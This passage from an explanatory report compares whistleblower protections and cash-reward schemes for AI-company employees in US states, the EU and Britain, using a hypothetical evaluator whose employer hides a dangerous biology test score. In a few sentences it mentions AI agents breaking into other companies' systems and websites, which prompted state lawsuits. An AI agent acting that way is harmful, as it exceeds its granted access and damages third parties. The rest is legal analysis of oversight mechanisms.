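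- the RAISE Act, from January 2027
- the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable security for personal data
- the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, against hacking and other unauthorised access to computers
- its general power to protect New Yorkers' privacy and act on violations of law.

The portal creates no new legal protection, and an employee who uses it depends on section 740 if her employer finds out. The list of laws also fits some reports better than others. An employee who saw an AI agent break into another company's systems could cite the hacking statute immediately. A biology score has little to do with hacking or personal data, so until January the office would need to rely on its general powers, perhaps by treating the published score as a deceptive claim.

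The evaluator works in California but could send her score to New York. She might then lose some protection under California law, because the Attorney General in SB 53's list of recipients is presumably California's. Section 1102.5 refers to government agencies in general, which may include New York's, but she would be safer if she also reported to California's Attorney General.

James also created an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A specialist unit could help an evaluator whose evidence is hard for ordinary lawyers to interpret. However, Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*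 (2026) reported in late November that the office was still looking for attorneys to staff it.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before final passage, copies most of California's whistleblower clause, including its definition of a covered employee, its danger standard and its anonymous channel with monthly updates. It also adds the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law, to California's list of recipients.

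The enforcement terms are much weaker. The engrossed text has no equivalent of California's provisions on legal fees, rules of proof or early court orders, and it creates no private right to sue. Its civil penalties, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations, do not cover retaliation. If a company dismisses the evaluator despite the ban, the clause alone gives her no clear way to enforce it.

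She would be better protected under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends and which covers employees in any job. The Act already protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether an employee makes them to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. The writer could therefore report the danger itself in Illinois, as he could in New York but not in California.

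SB 315 adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. Most surrounding provisions specify who may receive a report, but this one does not. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper that her company had published a misleading safety score. No other law in this section goes that far. A court might decide that the legislature did not intend such a large change, or that the sentence protects only reports of actual violations, so relying on it would be risky for an employee. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* confirms that the signed law kept both the employee protections and the amendment to the Whistleblower Act.

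The engrossed bill contains another careless drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but refers to them as reports made under section 30 instead of section 20, the whistleblower clause. Section 30 does not deal with employee reports. A court would probably treat this as a slip, but if the error remained in the signed Act, an employee could not be certain that her report would stay confidential.

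From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. An auditor who compared the published score with the test records might find the first run without the evaluator's help, though probably only months after the release.

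### Connecticut

Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*, it protects employees but does not require developers to disclose anything to the public. The writer would therefore lack the indirect help he would have in California. If his company published a misleading score, that would not breach Connecticut's frontier AI law, so he would have to find a violation of some other law, such as a ban on deceptive advertising.

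Davis Polk reads the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) as a ban on retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic dangers. The act's wording is less clear, because it forbids a developer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" under which managers may retaliate. A company that dismissed the evaluator without any such policy could argue that it had not broken the law. The clause on catastrophic dangers also does not list any outside recipients for reports.

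The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Attorney General can also ask for a court order that stays in force during an appeal, which would matter more than the penalty. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give people who use it "reasonable updates", but no monthly deadline applies.

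### The four states compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | October 2026 |
| Employees the AI law protects | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Probably none | As in California | As in California |
| What other staff may report | Violations | Violations and dangers | Violations and dangers | Mainly violations |
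| Outside recipients for a report of danger | Attorney General; federal authorities | Public bodies, under section 740 | Attorney General; emergency agency; federal authorities | None listed |
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Yes, with monthly updates | Probably not required | Yes, with monthly updates | Yes, by January 2027 |
| AI law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
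| Main remedy for retaliation | Employee's lawsuit, with legal fees and early court orders | Employee's lawsuit under section 740 | Claim under the Whistleblower Act | Attorney General's action, up to $1,000 per violation |

### Complaints and cases so far

No lawsuit or official finding under the employee clauses of these laws appears to have become public by December 2026. Only California's law has been in force for more than a few months. Employees' reports to the state's Attorney General are confidential, so some may have been made without becoming public. New York has not published how many tips it has received through the portal.

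State attorneys general have been more active under older laws. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites, and that state AI cases have generally relied on broad consumer-protection law. An employee with evidence of such an incident may therefore find an interested official even in a state without a frontier AI law, but her protection from dismissal would still depend on the state's general whistleblower statute.

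California's Attorney General will produce the first official figures indicating whether employees are using the new law, in annual reports that begin in January 2027. The reports must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety, so they are unlikely to show which company received a complaint or what its tests had found.

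## European and British protections as of 2026

Companies that sell AI models in the European Union, wherever they are based, must follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has explicitly covered people who report breaches of that Act. Britain relies on a 1996 employment statute that its government is now reviewing.

### The Whistleblower Directive

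The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for whistleblower protection that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. An employee who loses her job for reporting sues under national law, such as Irish or French law, so the wording of the national statute matters.

The Directive covers far more people than most American laws. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, staff of subcontractors and suppliers, former staff, and job applicants who report something they learned during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report, and organisations that the reporter owns or works for.

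The rule on organisations could help outside testers, because cancelling a contract for goods or services early can count as retaliation. A developer would probably break the law if it cancelled a testing firm's contract early because one of the firm's staff had reported a dangerous result. Senator Grassley's bill would not prevent such a cancellation.

People may report a "breach", meaning an act or omission that violates the EU rules the Directive covers or defeats their purpose. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and it can concern a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to conceal a breach. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope. Unlike Grassley's bill, the Directive does not make danger a separate ground for reporting.

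Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that acknowledgement. National authorities have the same deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. An employee can go straight to an authority without telling her employer first. Member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified keeps her protection.

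The Directive also protects an employee who makes her information public in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because someone may conceal the evidence.

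Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticises American law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience. The EU Directive only partly solves this problem. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, Koivula and Koch note that member states have implemented the right to go public differently, often allowing it only as a last resort.

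The Directive's rules of proof are more favourable to employees than those in Sarbanes-Oxley, which require an employee to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. Under the Directive, she has to show only that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds for its decision.

Under the Directive, a non-disclosure agreement cannot block a report if the employee had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the information was necessary to expose a breach. The same applies to trade secrets, but the Directive does not override the rules on classified information. Employees cannot sign these rights away, so the waiver of whistleblowing claims in OpenAI's 2024 release agreement would have had no effect on claims under the Directive.

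### Article 87 of the AI Act

The Directive applies only to listed areas of EU law, and the original list did not include the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

Before 2 August 2026, an employee had to connect her report to an area already on the Directive's list, such as product safety, consumer protection, data protection or network security. That would have been easy for a chatbot that leaked users' personal data, but harder for a biology score. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. The argument is plausible, but an employee who relied on it would have risked her job on an untested reading of the law. When the Commission opened its reporting tool in November 2025,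 Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) said legal protection would begin in August 2026.

Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might be slow to add the AI Act to their national statutes. An employee in one of those states could have a clear right under EU law but still have to argue in a national court that she can rely on it.

### Whether a hidden result is a breach

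The evaluator's report must concern a breach of the AI Act. The most relevant duties are in two articles about general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model and the results, and to give it on request to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

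Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Neither article requires the company to publish its biology score. Whether the company is in breach depends on what else it does with the two results.

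| What the company does | Is it a breach of the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Leaves the first run out of its technical documentation | Probably, under Article 53 |
| Weakens the test to get a lower score, then relies on that score | Probably, under Article 55, because the method is not state of the art |
| Records both runs but publishes only the second score | Not in itself, though consumer law may forbid a misleading claim |
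| Gives the AI Office only the second score when it asks for all results | Very probably, because the answer is incomplete |
| Records both runs and releases the model with weak safeguards | Possibly, because Article 55 requires it to reduce the risk |

The Directive's wording on the purpose of the rules helps the evaluator with the second case. Her company might claim that it complied with Article 55 because it ran a recognised test and recorded the result, but she could reply that removing the search tool after a bad score defeats the purpose of testing.

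The company's best defence is probably that it cannot have broken the Act three weeks before the release. Article 2(8), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the evaluator may report a breach that is very likely to occur, and a fixed release date is good evidence that one is. She would have a weaker case if the company kept the model for its own staff. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use would qualify.

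The AI Office has started sending companies formal requests for information, which could make hiding a score a clearer breach. The first requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. A provider can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the evaluator knew that her company had left the first score out of such an answer, she could report the omission without proving which test was better.

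The Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 to say that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources of information under the Act: alerts from a panel of independent scientists, citizens' complaints, complaints from companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers' reports. Of these sources, only a whistleblower is likely to know about an unpublished test before a model is released.

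### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies, called it the world's first channel of its kind. It is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems the Office supervises. This includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

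The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people submit reports and documents anonymously in any EU language. Through a secure inbox, they can follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. This matters when the evidence is technical, because the AI Office may need to ask how many attempts per question each test run allowed.

According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The Office aims to confirm receipt within seven days and to update the reporter on its investigation within three months, or six at most. The Office itself investigates possible breaches of the AI Act and refers other cases to national channels. AIWI acknowledged that it could not verify how well the confidentiality rules work in practice.

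The tool accepts some reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes an invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they do not violate the Act. An employee who reports a danger without reasonable grounds to believe that it involves a breach of EU law has to rely on anonymity or on whatever extra protection her national law provides. She might reasonably mistake the invitation for a promise of protection.

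An evaluator also has to choose the right form. The AI Office runs a separate complaints tool that requires a name and contact details, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. If she used it by mistake, she would reveal her identity to an office that could not treat her report as a valid complaint.

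The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received, and it has limited capacity to check them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. A small team could still make good use of a precise tip, since the Office can demand a company's test records or evaluate the model itself.

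### The evaluator in Dublin, Paris and San Francisco

If the evaluator worked in Dublin or Paris, she could send her first score straight to the AI Office. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. But Koivula and Koch expect people to be best protected if they report through a national authority, which can pass the case on. She could avoid the uncertainty by reporting to both.

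In Ireland, an AI employee might have trouble finding the right national authority. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, the government had not yet named a specialist body to receive AI reports, so she would probably have to report to the general Protected Disclosures Commissioner. In France, she could get help from the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that supports whistleblowers and redirects complaints outside its field.

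If a court in either country decided that her company had not breached the AI Act, she could still argue that she had reported a danger. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to the health or safety of any individual, and French law covers threats to the public interest.

None of these bodies has to give her a substantive answer before the release. If she went to a newspaper in the meantime, she would have to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest. The company would reply that it could withdraw the model from its servers if anything went wrong. Her argument would be much stronger if the company planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody could recall them. If the court rejected her argument, she would lose protection for the newspaper disclosure, but not for her earlier report to the AI Office.

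If she worked in San Francisco, the AI Office could still act on the same report, provided her company sells the model in Europe. But AIWI states that a California employee who uses the tool does not get the EU's protection against retaliation. According to Koivula and Koch, protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. They think the Directive covers people in the EU on foreign contracts and people abroad on EU contracts. On their reading, an American working in Dublin would be protected, but an Irish citizen working in San Francisco on a California contract would not.

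California law would not fill this gap. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers violations of federal, state and local rules, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators as recipients. The evaluator could also face a trade-secrets lawsuit, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act refers to federal, state and local officials. AIWI suggests that some American employees could get protection through the SEC if their company materially misled shareholders, but they would need to follow a separate procedure and get legal advice.

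She would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General first. If she reports only to EU authorities in Brussels, her main protection is anonymity, and her managers may guess who sent the report.

### British law

Britain's rules matter because Google DeepMind is based in London. HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) explains that the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker only if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed type of wrongdoing. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, miscarriages of justice and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament has since added sexual harassment, according to the UK Government's *Employment Rights Act 2025* factsheet.

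The evaluator would not have to name a law her company had broken, because danger and its concealment are both on the list. The danger also need not threaten a minimum number of people. But the wrongdoing must have happened, be happening or be likely to happen, and the company would argue that a stranger is unlikely to build a weapon with its model. She could answer that the danger she is reporting exists as soon as the model is available, even if no one uses it to cause harm.

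The law sets a higher threshold for reports to outside bodies. A worker who tells her employer needs only to reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest and that it shows wrongdoing. If she goes to a regulator or other "prescribed person", she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) explains. The evaluator ran the test herself, so she should meet this condition. A colleague who had only overheard two managers discussing the score might not, and would be safer reporting to the company, even though it hid the score.

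A worker has to find which of the more than 90 prescribed persons is responsible for her subject. Disclosures to the press must meet even stricter conditions.

An employee who loses her job has seven days to apply for interim relief. An employment tribunal can then order the company to take her back or keep paying her until the tribunal decides the case. That would help someone whose visa or mortgage depends on her job, but a week is very little time to find a lawyer.

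Outside parts of the financial sector, British employers have no legal duty to maintain a whistleblowing policy, keep reports confidential or follow them up, according to Macfarlanes' *Government launches most significant review of whistleblowing framework in over 25 years* (2026). The EU Whistleblowing Directive imposes all three duties on companies with 50 or more workers.

### The British consultation

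In November 2025, the minister Kate Dearden conceded in a written answer that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025). The government opened a consultation on 12 October 2026 that closes on 8 January 2027, and Macfarlanes expects a formal response later that year.

One question in the UK government's consultation on whistleblowing law is whether the existing list of wrongdoing adequately covers risks from AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure (Withers, *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law*, 2026).

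The answer would make little difference to the evaluator, because a bioweapons risk already fits the health and safety category. It could matter more to a security engineer who found that a foreign government could easily steal the model. The theft might not endanger anyone's health, and the company's weak security might not break any law, so the engineer would have trouble fitting the problem into the current list.

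Several of the general proposals could help AI employees more. The government asks whether to remove the "substantially true" condition for reports to regulators, extend the deadline for seeking interim relief to 14 days, and protect certain self-employed people. It is also considering a legal duty for private employers with at least 50 employees to have whistleblowing procedures, possibly modelled on Ireland's. Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) predicts that this duty would have less effect than it might seem, because most large and medium-sized British businesses already have such procedures.

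Some campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower that would receive reports and pass them to the right regulator. The government's initial view is that this is unnecessary, and it prefers an AI-assisted tool to help workers identify the correct prescribed person. Such a tool might direct the evaluator's report to the right regulator, but it would not ensure that anyone at the regulator could interpret a biology score.

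### Differences from the American approach

American legislators have written separate whistleblower clauses for AI, whereas the EU applied its general Whistleblower Directive to the AI Act, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out. In Paris, a technical writer who saw a manager delete an evaluation score would have the same rights as the evaluator, but the whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 probably excludes the writer. The Directive also treats public and private staff alike. In the United States, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build most of the models.

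Enforcement of the Directive varies among member states. It requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for retaliation but lets each state set the amounts. States must also provide full compensation and some form of interim relief, again under their own rules. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report which found that several states needed to improve the scope of their laws and their measures against retaliation. Employees in different member states who send identical reports to the AI Office could therefore have different prospects in court.

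European law also gives AI whistleblowers no financial reward. AIWI confirms that the AI Office does not pay for reports, even though providers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain already pays some informants in tax and cartel cases, and its government now supports rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office, according to Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026). These rewards would come from the penalty imposed on the company. The evaluator could not claim one for reporting a biological danger, but she might if the company had used the false score to defraud investors.

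## Cash rewards for informants: the SEC programme and its use for AI

Britain plans to reward evidence of economic crime but not warnings of danger, and the best-known American scheme has the same limit. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays informants a bounty, which is a share of the money the government collects when their tips lead to penalties for breaking securities law. The National Whistleblower Center points out that AI employees can already use this programme when their company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. To qualify, an employee who has found that a model is dangerous therefore has to show that the company misled investors about it.

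### From tip to payment

Suppose the evaluator's company raised money by showing investors the lower of its two biology scores. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), her claim would go through these steps:

1. She submits the first score through the SEC's online portal or on a paper form, with a declaration under penalty of perjury.
2. SEC staff review the tip and decide whether to investigate. They generally do not tell anyone whether they have opened a case.
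3. If the case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. She has 90 days to apply for an award, and it is her responsibility to watch for the notice.
4. The SEC decides whether her tip led to the case. If it did, she gets between 10 and 30% of the money collected, which she may have to share with other informants.

The evaluator's information has to be "original", meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. She also has to provide it voluntarily, before the SEC, Congress or another authority asks her about the subject. She ran the test herself and nobody has asked her about it, so she should meet both conditions.

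An informant can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the tip for her, but she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. The SEC also warns that it may have to produce documents in court that reveal who an informant is.

The size of the award depends mainly on how significant the information was and how much the informant helped investigators. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30% if the award would not exceed $5 million. The presumption does not apply if she delayed unreasonably, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's own compliance system. Even when the presumption applies, the SEC can pay less if she gave only limited help, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

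An employee can go to the SEC without reporting internally first. If she does report internally, she has 120 days to give the SEC the same information, and the SEC then treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report. When the SEC (2011) adopted these rules, it added that she would get credit for everything the company provided if the company reported itself. The same 120 days apply if she goes first to Congress, a federal agency or a state attorney general, but not if she goes first to a newspaper. The evaluator could therefore report the danger to California's Attorney General under SB 53 and still claim an SEC award later.

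Some safety staff may be unable to claim an SEC reward. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the SEC normally pays nothing for information that people obtained because their main duties involve compliance or internal audit, or because they work for an outside firm that performs those functions. A model tester is not obviously a compliance officer, but the SEC might treat her as one if her job is to check whether models stay within the company's safety framework. Safety staff could therefore have a weaker claim to a reward than other employees, even though SB 53 protects them best.

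Under exceptions to the rule, compliance staff can claim an award 120 days after telling a supervisor or the chief legal officer, or immediately if they reasonably believe reporting is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause investors substantial financial harm. In June 2026 the SEC used the second exception to award a chief compliance officer 30%, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Outten & Golden. The evaluator would also need that exception because the release is three weeks away, and she would have to base her case on harm to investors rather than the risk of biological weapons.

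An employee can report internally first without endangering her reward, but she risks being dismissed without Dodd-Frank's protection. Paul Somers, a vice-president, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations but had not told the SEC before his company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. According to the National Law Review, Dodd-Frank now protects an employee who reports internally only if she also told the SEC before the company retaliated.

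The ruling matters most at private companies, where Sarbanes-Oxley usually does not protect an employee who reports fraud only to her supervisor. The evaluator should therefore file with the SEC before emailing her manager, or at least on the same day.

### How many people the SEC pays

The figures for the past four fiscal years, which end on 30 September, come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

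| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | Over $158 million | 348 |

A few very large payments make up much of the totals. One award of $279 million was almost half of the 2023 total. In 2026, the SEC granted awards averaging about $2.4 million to 65 people, but one person received more than $50 million and the other 64 averaged about $1.7 million.

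The SEC made roughly one award for every 400 tips in 2026, but a well-informed employee has better odds than this suggests. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Many other tips contain little that the SEC could investigate. The awards were also for tips from earlier years.

People who apply for an award have better odds, though most of them still fail. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, or about 85%. Some of the rejected applicants had no real connection to the case they named, so the denial rate alone cannot show that the SEC is treating good informants badly. Global Investigations Review's *“Disturbing” Drop in Whistleblower Payouts Alarms Lawyers* (2026) quoted Christina McGlosson, a former official at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as saying that neither agency's leaders seemed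 to treat supporting whistleblowers as a priority. The SEC's awards recovered later in 2026.

The SEC's denial of an award in February 2026 is harder to defend. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC’s Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* (2026) reported that the SEC denied it because staff had not read the informant's submission. The SEC reasoned that an unread tip could not have led to the case. An evaluator could therefore send accurate test records, see the SEC punish her company and still receive nothing.

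Payment is also slow. An inspector general's audit found that informants waited more than a year on average for a final decision on their award, even after the SEC had used their information, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). Before late 2019 the average was nearly four years. The investigation comes before that wait, so a dismissed employee could not count on the money to pay her rent or her lawyer.

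Future awards may be smaller because the SEC is imposing smaller penalties. The National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) reports that the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, the lowest figure since at least 2018. Even if informants had started every case and received the maximum share, the awards would have totalled less than $330 million.

### When a hidden finding misleads investors

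The SEC cannot act on a danger that does not involve securities law, although it may pass the tip to another agency. The evaluator's tip would have to show that her company made a false or misleading statement and that a reasonable investor would have considered the truth important.

A company's silence is usually not enough to support a fraud claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over a pure omission, where the company says nothing about the subject. The evaluator's company published the second score and left out the first, which gives her a half-truth to report.

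A general warning may not protect the company either. In a 2021 case, *In re Alphabet*, investors alleged that Google's parent company had made misleading statements about cybersecurity risks when Google already knew about a software flaw that had exposed users' data. The federal appeals court that covers California let the main claims proceed, because warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. A developer would face the same argument if it warned investors that its models "could" help with weapons while holding a test result showing that one already did.

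The company could make a good case that the two scores measured different things, that it explained its method, or that investors cared about revenue rather than biology tests. Some investors might even see the higher score as good news, since it suggests a more capable model. The evaluator's best reply would be that the first score would have delayed the launch under the company's own safety framework, and that investors care about such delays.

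The SEC has punished misleading claims about AI, but mostly claims that made products sound better than they were. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Neither penalty was large enough to produce a whistleblower award. In April 2025, the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers were processing. That case shows that the SEC will pursue a private AI company. The evaluator, however, would be reporting a company that had understated what its model could do, and no SEC case over a hidden dangerous capability appears to be public.

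The April 2026 award of more than $50 million is a closer comparison. The company in that case had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). A developer that hid a result likely to delay its main product could mislead investors about its prospects in much the same way.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

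Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google's parent company has been public since 2004. OpenAI is still private but may list as early as 2027.

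Anthropic's employees could claim SEC awards before the listing, because the ban on defrauding investors also applies to private companies. The listing mainly strengthens their protection from retaliation and increases the number of official statements that a hidden result could make misleading.

| | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| SEC award for exposing securities fraud | Available | Available |
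| Protection after a report to the SEC | Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Protection after an internal report only | Usually none under securities law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Statements to investors | Mostly private presentations and contracts | Prospectus, annual and quarterly reports, public announcements |

An employee of a listed company can compare a test result with the company's published reports, while an employee of a private company may never see what its executives told investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight mechanisms. If an employee knew of an incident that made such a warning misleading, she could quote the warning in her tip to the SEC. There is no public evidence that Anthropic hid such an incident.

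Anthropic's listing also changed what its employees stand to lose. OpenAI can decide who sells units in its tender offers, but a company cannot easily stop a former employee from selling freely traded shares on an exchange. Most existing Anthropic holders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

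Reporting a dangerous finding might earn an employee an award, but it could also reduce the value of her shares in the company, and of her colleagues' shares. If the finding is important enough to interest the SEC, she generally cannot sell while it remains secret, because that would be insider trading. If it becomes public, the price may fall before she can sell.

The SEC also brings few cases against listed companies. Less than 7% of its stand-alone actions in fiscal 2026 targeted these companies or their subsidiaries, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). That is about 16 cases among thousands of listed companies.

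### Suing on the government's behalf

AI companies also sell to government agencies, and the False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud in those sales. An informant can sue the company herself in the government's name. She files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. She gets 15 to 25% of the recovery if it does and 25 to 30% if she wins without it. An SEC informant cannot pursue the case herself, so her claim ends if the SEC does not act.

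The sums are large because a company found liable can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes nearly $53 billion, about 70% of the government's civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, to whistleblowers. The firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in the law's success, but it took the figures from Justice Department statistics.

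The Act could help the evaluator if her company sold the model to a federal agency and gave it the second score as proof of safety. If the agency paid $10 million and a court treated the whole price as lost, the company could owe $30 million, and her share would be between $4.5 million and $9 million. The difficult part would be proving that the score mattered to the sale. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this requirement "demanding", and a company could defend itself by showing that the agency would have paid anyway, perhaps because it bought the model to summarise documents and did not care about biology.

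### What a share of the fine would be worth

Neither law offers a reward for reporting danger alone. A legislature could add a reward to an AI safety law, but the amount would depend on the size of that law's fines.

California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If the state paid informants 30%, the evaluator could receive at most $300,000 for exposing one violation. The SEC's threshold for awards is more than $1 million, so a single maximum penalty would not meet it. A state penalty also cannot earn an SEC award without a successful SEC case. Several violations could produce a larger sum, but a company that publishes one misleading score may have committed only one or two.

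The $300,000 is also uncertain. If the evaluator thought she had a one-in-five chance of getting it, the offer would be worth $60,000 to her on average. Sayidali and colleagues report that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity. At the same odds and 30% share, a fine would have to exceed $33 million for the expected reward to match that amount.

Kokotajlo's case is an imperfect measure of what an employee could lose by reporting. He risked his equity by refusing to sign an agreement, not by sending a regulator a test result, and an employee who reports might keep her job. Still, the comparison shows that the reward would be small compared with the wealth of many AI employees. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to create thousands of millionaires on paper.

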